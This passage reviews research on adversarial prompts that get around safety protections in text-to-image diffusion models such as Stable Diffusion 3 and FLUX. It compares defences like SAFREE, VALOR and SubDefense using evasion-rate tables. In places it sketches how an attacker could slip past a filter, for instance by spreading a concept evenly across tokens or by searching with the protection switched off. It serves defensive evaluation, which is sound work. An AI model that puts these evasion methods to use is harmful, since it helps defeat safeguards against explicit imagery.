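SDXL is closest to version 1.4 because it uses two CLIP-type encoders and an ordinary guidance step. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 add the text-only model T5 to their CLIP encoders. FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, relies mainly on T5 and takes only one summary vector from CLIP.

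Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, argue that Ring-A-Bell breaks down with the T5 text encoder. They computed its concept vector for nudity from 50 published sentence pairs, once with CLIP and once with T5, and looked up the words with the closest embeddings. The closest words were synonyms for nudity with CLIP, but unrelated words such as "matter" and "leader" with T5. They conclude that T5 represents whole sentences, so a vector built from word-level contrasts has little meaning there. They also report that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion did little to bring back erased concepts on FLUX.

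The word lookup is an incomplete test because Ring-A-Bell searches for a string of tokens whose combined embedding matches the target, and such a string may exist even when no single word is close to the target. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, an adapted version of Ring-A-Bell often worked on an unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5, although it may have succeeded because of that model's CLIP encoders.

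They also consider gradient-based searches to take too much computation on FLUX. T5's embedding of a prompt has up to 256 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 18 times as many as CLIP's, and optimising one prompt can take more than 20 minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk takes about as long on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the time alone would not deter a determined attacker. Their attack, ReFlux, retrains a small part of the model, so it tests weight-edited copies that people can download.

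### Guidance on newer models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of adversarial prompts against a guided version of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. How far the earlier results extend to these models can therefore only be inferred, and it depends on how each model applies guidance.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still computes separate predictions with and without the prompt. Its network predicts a velocity (the direction from the noisy latent towards a clean one) instead of the noise, but *Haste Makes Waste?* gives the same guidance formula with velocities in place of noise predictions. The offset condition therefore still applies, and a prompt can in principle outweigh or get around a negative prompt, as on version 1.4. Whether T5 makes such a prompt harder to find is unknown.

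FLUX Dev, by contrast, was trained with guidance distillation, so it takes the guidance scale as an input and produces the guided result in a single pass. A provider can still run the network a second time on a negative prompt and extrapolate between the two results, but both already contain the guidance. In the earlier example, a prompt that exactly matched the concept left 1.0 of it under a negative prompt. If each prediction already includes guidance at a scale of 7.5, both have a concept element of 7.5, so their difference is zero and the sampler returns 7.5, the full strength of the concept. Guidance collapse would therefore be much worse on such a model, although nobody appears to have measured it.

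In theory, subtracting a separate safety term, as SLD does, avoids that problem. If the built-in guidance were exact, the output of simplified SLD would equal the prediction for the prompt, minus the prediction for the safety concept, plus the prediction for an empty prompt. But distillation does not seem to preserve the concept's direction that well. *Haste Makes Waste?* measures the difference between a model's predictions with and without a concept, which is what negative guidance subtracts. In few-step models, this difference was larger than in the slower models they learned from, and its direction had rotated. Built-in guidance should make the difference larger, but the rotation means that a provider would subtract something other than the intended concept.

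*VSF* (2025) describes classifier-free guidance as incompatible with models distilled to run in one to eight steps. It cites earlier work in which very short runs mixed features of the prompt and the negative prompt into one image. In such runs, a negative prompt that names nudity could add nudity to the image.

A provider that can't use guidance has to rely more on weight editing, which is also less effective on these models. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports the share of pictures generated from 1,000 explicit prompts, without any attack, that NudeNet flagged.

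| Share of pictures flagged | Unprotected | Edited with ESD |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large, 28 steps | 24.3% | 8.2% |
| SD3.5 Turbo, 4 steps | 32.3% | 15.0% |
| FLUX Dev, 50 steps | 25.6% | 5.7% |
| FLUX SCFM, 4 steps | 32.8% | 8.4% |

DICE, an editing method designed for few-step models, cut the rate on the four-step FLUX Schnell to 4.6 per cent, compared with at least 16.1 per cent for earlier methods. The paper also reports tests of Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk on FLUX and SD3.5 Turbo, but only against defences that edit the weights.

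Several substitutes for standard negative guidance act on the network's attention layers instead of its final prediction. *VSF* flips the sign of the values that the negative prompt contributes to attention. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) works on both FLUX Dev and few-step models, but its example negative prompts, such as "low resolution, blurry", concern picture quality rather than safety. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares a new method with these two on FLUX and reports finding no settings that made *VSF* work satisfactorily on SD3.5 Large.

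All of these methods use a negative text that the provider could fix in advance, so a prompt might still evade them by asking for something the text does not cover. It is harder to predict whether a prompt could outweigh the text, because the offset condition describes the subtraction of whole predictions and does not apply to changes inside attention layers.

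## Does protection that adapts to the prompt resist these attacks?

A prompt can outweigh a fixed safety concept or get around it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed protections that adapt to each prompt without changing the model's weights, and in their developers' tests these usually have much lower evasion rates than SLD. Most of those tests reuse prompts that earlier attacks found against older safeguards, so they do not show how well the protections would work against an informed attacker, meaning someone who knows how a protection works and searches for prompts that defeat it.

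The published scores of SAFREE and VALOR, two defences discussed below, come from reused prompts. Chen and colleagues instead repeated several attacks against their own defence, SubDefense, and one attack still succeeded three times out of four.

Repeating an attack is not enough to test a protection. P4D found more working prompts against guided models when Chin and colleagues turned the guidance off during the search, so a protection can look strong only because it makes the search harder. An informed attacker would search with the protection on and off and keep every prompt that worked, so the evasion rate from a single repeated attack is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

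### How SAFREE filters a prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompt embedding before it reaches the denoising network. The provider lists phrases for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings span a subspace. SAFREE then leaves out each token in turn, averages the embeddings of the remaining tokens, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. It flags a token if leaving it out puts the average at least 1 per cent further away than leaving out the other tokens does.

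Suppose each token's embedding had two numbers, one for umbrellas and one for everything else, and the provider wants no umbrellas. A prompt has two tokens at $(0, 1)$ and one at $(1, 0)$. Without the third token, the average is $(0, 1)$, at a distance of 1 from the umbrella direction. Without either of the others, it is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a distance of 0.5. SAFREE flags the third token and replaces its embedding $p$ with

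$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\text{in}}\,(\mathrm{Id} - P_C)\,p.$$

$P_C$ projects onto the concept subspace, so subtracting it from the identity $\mathrm{Id}$ removes the part of an embedding inside that subspace. $P_{\text{in}}$ then projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own averaged embeddings, which keeps the picture close to the rest of the request. SAFREE does not change the embeddings of tokens it did not flag.

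The protection also adapts how many denoising steps use the filtered embedding. The number is $10\,\sigma(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}}))$, rounded, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $p$ and $p_{\text{proj}}$ are the original and projected prompt embeddings. This gives 5 steps when the two are identical and at most 9 when they point in opposite directions. These are probably the first steps, since a change in the last few would come too late to remove an object. A third component adjusts the network's features for broad layout and colour.

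The first projection works well against outweighing because it turns $(1, 0.5)$ and $(10, 0.5)$ into the same $(0, 0.5)$, so asking for more of the concept doesn't help the attacker. SLD, by contrast, subtracts a push of limited size. However, the second projection, back into the prompt's own space, can restore some of the concept. In an extreme case where the prompt's embeddings all lie along $(1, 1)$, the first projection turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$ and the second turns that into $(0.5, 0.5)$, so half of the umbrella component returns.

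The formulas suggest that an attacker might evade SAFREE by spreading a concept evenly across tokens. If all three tokens in the example were $(1/3, 2/3)$, the prompt would contain the same total amount of the umbrella concept. Leaving out any one token would give the same distance, so SAFREE would flag none of them and let the prompt through unchanged. It is unclear how closely real text can approach such an even spread. The filter also covers at most nine of the usual 50 or so steps, so the original embedding steers the rest. Even during the filtered steps, a prompt can evade the filter if it leads to the unwanted content through embeddings outside the subspace.

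### What SAFREE's scores measure

Yoon and colleagues ran five existing sets of nudity prompts.

| Evasion rate | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, no protection | 17.8% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 98.7% | 95.7% |
| SD 1.4, SLD Max | 11.5% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 83.7% |
| SD 1.4, SAFREE | 3.4% | 11.4% | 28.2% | 38.4% | 58.5% |
| SDXL, no protection | – | 53.2% | 34.5% | 70.9% | 50.1% |
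| SDXL, SAFREE | – | 24.1% | 24.6% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| SD 3, no protection | – | 64.6% | 59.8% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| SD 3, SAFREE | – | 43.0% | 30.2% | 27.1% | 16.5% |

On version 1.4, SAFREE resists attacks better than SLD at Max on every prompt set and does less damage to harmless images. Its FID, which here measures distance from the unprotected model's images, is 36.4, compared with 50.5 for Max. It takes about as long per image as SLD. But more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still worked against SAFREE, even though they weren't designed to defeat it.

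Ring-A-Bell's success rate is low because its prompts lie close to the nudity subspace, which SAFREE detects. Yoon and colleagues found that they lie much closer to it than ordinary captions do, as one would expect from an attack that adds a concept vector to the embedding. MMA-Diffusion also aims for the embedding of an explicit prompt, so closeness alone can't explain why it succeeds much more often. Its longer strings may spread the concept over more tokens, but nobody has measured this.

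SAFREE is less effective against Ring-A-Bell on newer models. Based on attack success rates with and without SAFREE, it stopped 86 per cent of the prompts that worked on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 55 per cent on SDXL and 33 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3. Against MMA-Diffusion, its protection improved from 39 per cent on version 1.4 to about two thirds on the other two models. The Ring-A-Bell figures are consistent with a set of only 79 prompts, but the fall from 86 to 33 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

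The P4D figures are consistent with a set of 151 prompts, the same number that Chin and colleagues found to work on all four of their protected models. If Yoon and colleagues used that set, the test would be much harder for ESD, SLD and a negative prompt than for SAFREE, because every prompt had already evaded those three.

The comparison under UnlearnDiffAtk has a similar problem. ESD's rate is 76.1 per cent, higher than the unprotected model's 69.7 and equal to the rate Zhang and colleagues measured with prompts optimised against ESD itself. SAFREE's 28.2 per cent probably comes from prompts not tailored to it, so the gap between the two is weak evidence of which protection is stronger.

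SAFREE's lead over SLD also narrows in an independent test on ordinary prompts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, ran I2P's sexual prompts and checked the pictures with Stable Diffusion's output checker, which passed 92.2 per cent of SAFREE's pictures and 91.8 per cent of those from SLD at Max. Max did slightly better on two other detectors. SAFREE still had better image quality, with an FID of 20.0 on everyday captions against 29.7 for SLD.

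*TEA* (2026) describes defences that project, mask or steer during generation as still vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and proposes aligning the text encoder instead. The claim about these defences appears in its review of earlier work, without a measurement of SAFREE.

A proper test would also have to account for SAFREE's hard thresholds. SAFREE either flags a token or leaves it alone, and it rounds the number of filtered steps, so gradients through the filter would give little guidance on how to cross those thresholds. Given the P4D experiment, if a gradient-based search through the filter failed, the tester would still need to search for prompts with the filter off and then try them with it on.

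### Recognising the prompt first

Two other defences run a detector on the prompt before generation and use the result to adjust how the generator behaves. The attacker then also has to evade the detector or make it misclassify the prompt.

*Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the image from two latents. A detector assigns the prompt to a category of unsafe content, either by finding the nearest labelled cluster in the text encoder's embedding space or by asking a language model. Each category has a safe counterpart, such as "full clothing" for sexual content. The sampler runs twice in parallel from the same starting noise, once with the user's prompt and once with the safe text, and combines the two latents by a weighted sum. This is meant to preserve the composition of the requested scene while the safe text replaces the unwanted details.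 The paper's formula drops the safe run in the later steps, which contradicts its description of the method, so the formula probably drops the wrong run.

The detector chooses the direction of the correction, so this method could cover content that one fixed safety concept misses. The detector's accuracy reached 100 per cent on whether a prompt was unsafe and 78 per cent on the category. However, Vice and colleagues tested image generation using the labels supplied with the datasets, to keep the detector's mistakes out of the results, so those experiments measure the dual reconstruction only with correct labels. An adversarial prompt that lands in the wrong cluster might receive an irrelevant safe text or none at all. Even with the right label, the unsafe prompt contributes one of the two latents, so outweighing remains possible in theory.

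Zhao and colleagues' system, VALOR, looks for blocked words in the prompt, compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases, and checks for activities that clash with their setting. If it finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt to be safer while trying to keep the user's intention. A classifier then inspects the finished picture. If the picture fails, the generator makes another, with a few words added to the prompt asking for something like an illustration.

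Neither route matters much once VALOR has rewritten a prompt, because the attacker's wording no longer reaches the denoising network. If VALOR misses a prompt, it goes through unchanged, and only the picture check is left. In a test of ambiguous wording, VALOR missed up to a third of the problem prompts when it used the smallest of the four language models that Zhao and colleagues tried.

They tested VALOR on prompts from QF-Attack and MMA-Diffusion, both mentioned above, and from two other attacks. SneakyPrompt swaps words by trial and error until a prompt passes a filter, and MMP-Attack adds a suffix that pulls the prompt towards a reference picture. With VALOR, between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the images were safe, compared with 81 to 89 per cent for SLD at Max and 34 to 64 per cent without protection.

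The attacks in this test were weak. On the unprotected model, the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced an unsafe picture only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the set that Yoon and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues built their MMA-Diffusion prompts from I2P's sexual prompts and used a different detector, which may explain the gap.

VALOR's own scores are also inconsistent. In one comparison, 92.7 per cent of its pictures for I2P's sexual prompts were rated safe, and in another, 100 per cent were. SLD at Max scores 91.8 per cent in both, so at the lower figure VALOR is less than one percentage point ahead. The second comparison may include the step that redraws unsafe pictures. If that step uses the same output checker that produced the scores, VALOR redraws the pictures that would have lowered its score, and its rate overstates how many pictures a person would consider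 safe.

An attacker has no gradient to follow through a language model that rewrites prompts, so a more suitable test would be a search that learns from the returned images, like RPG-RT, which Cao and colleagues used against SLD. Zhao and colleagues report no such attack on VALOR.

### Guidance that varies with the image

Another response is to keep negative guidance but vary its strength during generation, as in the rule that Koulischer and colleagues derived. This is aimed at prompts that outweigh the guidance, because the guidance pushes harder against a concept when the prompt calls for more of it, up to the cap that practical versions need.

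Adaptive protection does much less against prompts that avoid the safety concept by asking for something related. If the safety concept is umbrellas, a raincoat prompt would barely raise Choi and colleagues' estimate of how much of the concept an image contains, so guidance based on that estimate would stay weak when the provider needs it to be strong.

Choi and colleagues' results on Ring-A-Bell prompts can't show how well such guidance would resist an informed attacker. Ring-A-Bell never runs the protected sampler, and many of its prompts closely match the safety concept, which is where adaptive guidance should work best. A harder test would look for prompts that keep the estimate low but still produce a picture of the concept.

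### Blocking many directions at once

If prompts evade a safety concept because it covers only one direction, blocking more directions should stop more of them. SubDefense, the counterpart to Chen and colleagues' attack SubAttack, provides a test of this idea. SubAttack learns vectors for a concept, and SubDefense removes the directions of those vectors from the embedding of every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. SubDefense isn't adaptive, since it treats every prompt alike.

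Chen and colleagues designed their defense to be added to weight-edited models, but they also tested it on unedited Stable Diffusion. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded as they blocked more directions.

| Directions blocked | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | SubAttack, churches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.89% | 100% |
| 10 | 89.47% | 80% |
| 20 | 76.84% | 78.33% |
| 50 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 38.94% | 46.67% |
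| 150 | 23.16% | 21.67% |
| 200 | 8.42% | 10% |

When SubDefense blocked ten directions, it stopped only 8 of the 93 Ring-A-Bell prompts that had worked (assuming a set of 95). The attack success rate kept falling as it blocked further groups, which suggests that many different embeddings lead to the concept and that blocking a few leaves the others open. This supports the explanation that attacks go around negative guidance, but only indirectly, because SubDefense acts on the text encoder's input and negative guidance acts on noise predictions.

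Some of the fall in evasion may occur because each token embedding has only 768 numbers, so blocking 200 directions removes about a quarter of the space and could weaken any prompt. The test has no control that blocks 200 random directions to measure this effect, but Chen and colleagues' results for harmless pictures on ESD partly fill the gap. Across 10,000 everyday captions, the CLIP score for agreement between caption and picture fell from 30.13 to 29.58 with 100 directions blocked and 28.54 with 200. FID rose from 18.2 to 19.2 and then 20.9. Most ordinary content apparently survives, so general damage is unlikely to explain a fall in evasion from 98 to 8 per cent.

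Blocking directions does some damage, which Chen and colleagues consider significant beyond 100 directions, where Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 39 per cent of the time on the unedited model. Averages can also hide damage to neighbouring concepts. When they blocked directions for Van Gogh's style on a model edited with ESD, agreement with the prompt fell slightly for Monet and Picasso and rose for Cézanne.

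Another experiment suggests why a defender may never finish the list. Chen and colleagues learned 100 directions several times, again on ESD, using different pictures and random starts. They compared the resulting subspaces with a measure that is 1 for identical subspaces and would average 0.13 for random ones, and the scores were between 0.31 and 0.32. The subspaces overlapped far more than chance would produce, but each run also produced a good deal that the others did not. An attacker who repeats the search could therefore find directions that the defender's run missed.

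### When the attacker searches again

Chen and colleagues tested this on ESD with 100 directions blocked. They reran SubAttack and Concept Inversion from scratch against the defended model, so the learned vectors could adapt to what remained. The table also includes their UnlearnDiffAtk results for their own prompts and I2P's.

| Nudity on ESD, evasion rate | Before SubDefense | After SubDefense |
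|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.11% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, own prompts | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, I2P prompts | 74.47% | 41.13% |
| SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |
| Concept Inversion | 85.11% | 75.67% |

On I2P, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 41 per cent of the time, and between 45 and 59 per cent on three other edited models with the same defence. The defence appeared to hold against this attack on their own prompts, but those prompts name the concept and most I2P prompts do not. Blocking the directions closest to the concept's name may do little against prompts that describe it in other words.

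SubAttack also lost more than half of its success, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of the attack's five vectors worked. The defender had an advantage in this test because the blocked directions came from the same method as the attack. Concept Inversion, which isn't restricted to combinations of existing words as SubAttack is, lost very little. Chen and colleagues removed the blocked directions from its learned vector too, so it must have relied on the rest of the vector.

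They could push Concept Inversion's rate down, at a price.

| Directions blocked on ESD | 0 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Inversion, evasion rate | 85.11% | 75.67% | 18.11% |
| Agreement with everyday captions (CLIP score) | 30.13 | 29.58 | 24.72 |

Getting the rate below 10 per cent took 390 directions, about half of the embedding space. A provider is unlikely to accept that much damage to ordinary pictures, so an informed attacker has broken this defence at practical settings. However, Concept Inversion requires inserting vectors into the model, which users of a hosted service can't do. The 41 per cent on I2P is more relevant to them because UnlearnDiffAtk produces text, although its search still needs the protected model's weights.

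Combining SubDefense with STEREO, an edited model whose developers trained it against attacks, comes closest to resisting these attacks. A fresh run of SubAttack succeeded against STEREO 21.67 per cent of the time, and blocking 20 directions with SubDefense cut that to 6.67 per cent. The comparison covers only SubAttack, so it doesn't show whether Concept Inversion would do as well here as it did on ESD. Because STEREO's weights are edited, the result also isn't evidence that adaptive protection works on its own.

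The test of *SafeGuider* with an altered end-of-text embedding is also better evidence than a score on old prompts, because the attack targeted the defence itself. The attacker failed to turn that embedding into a prompt, but a better search could find one.
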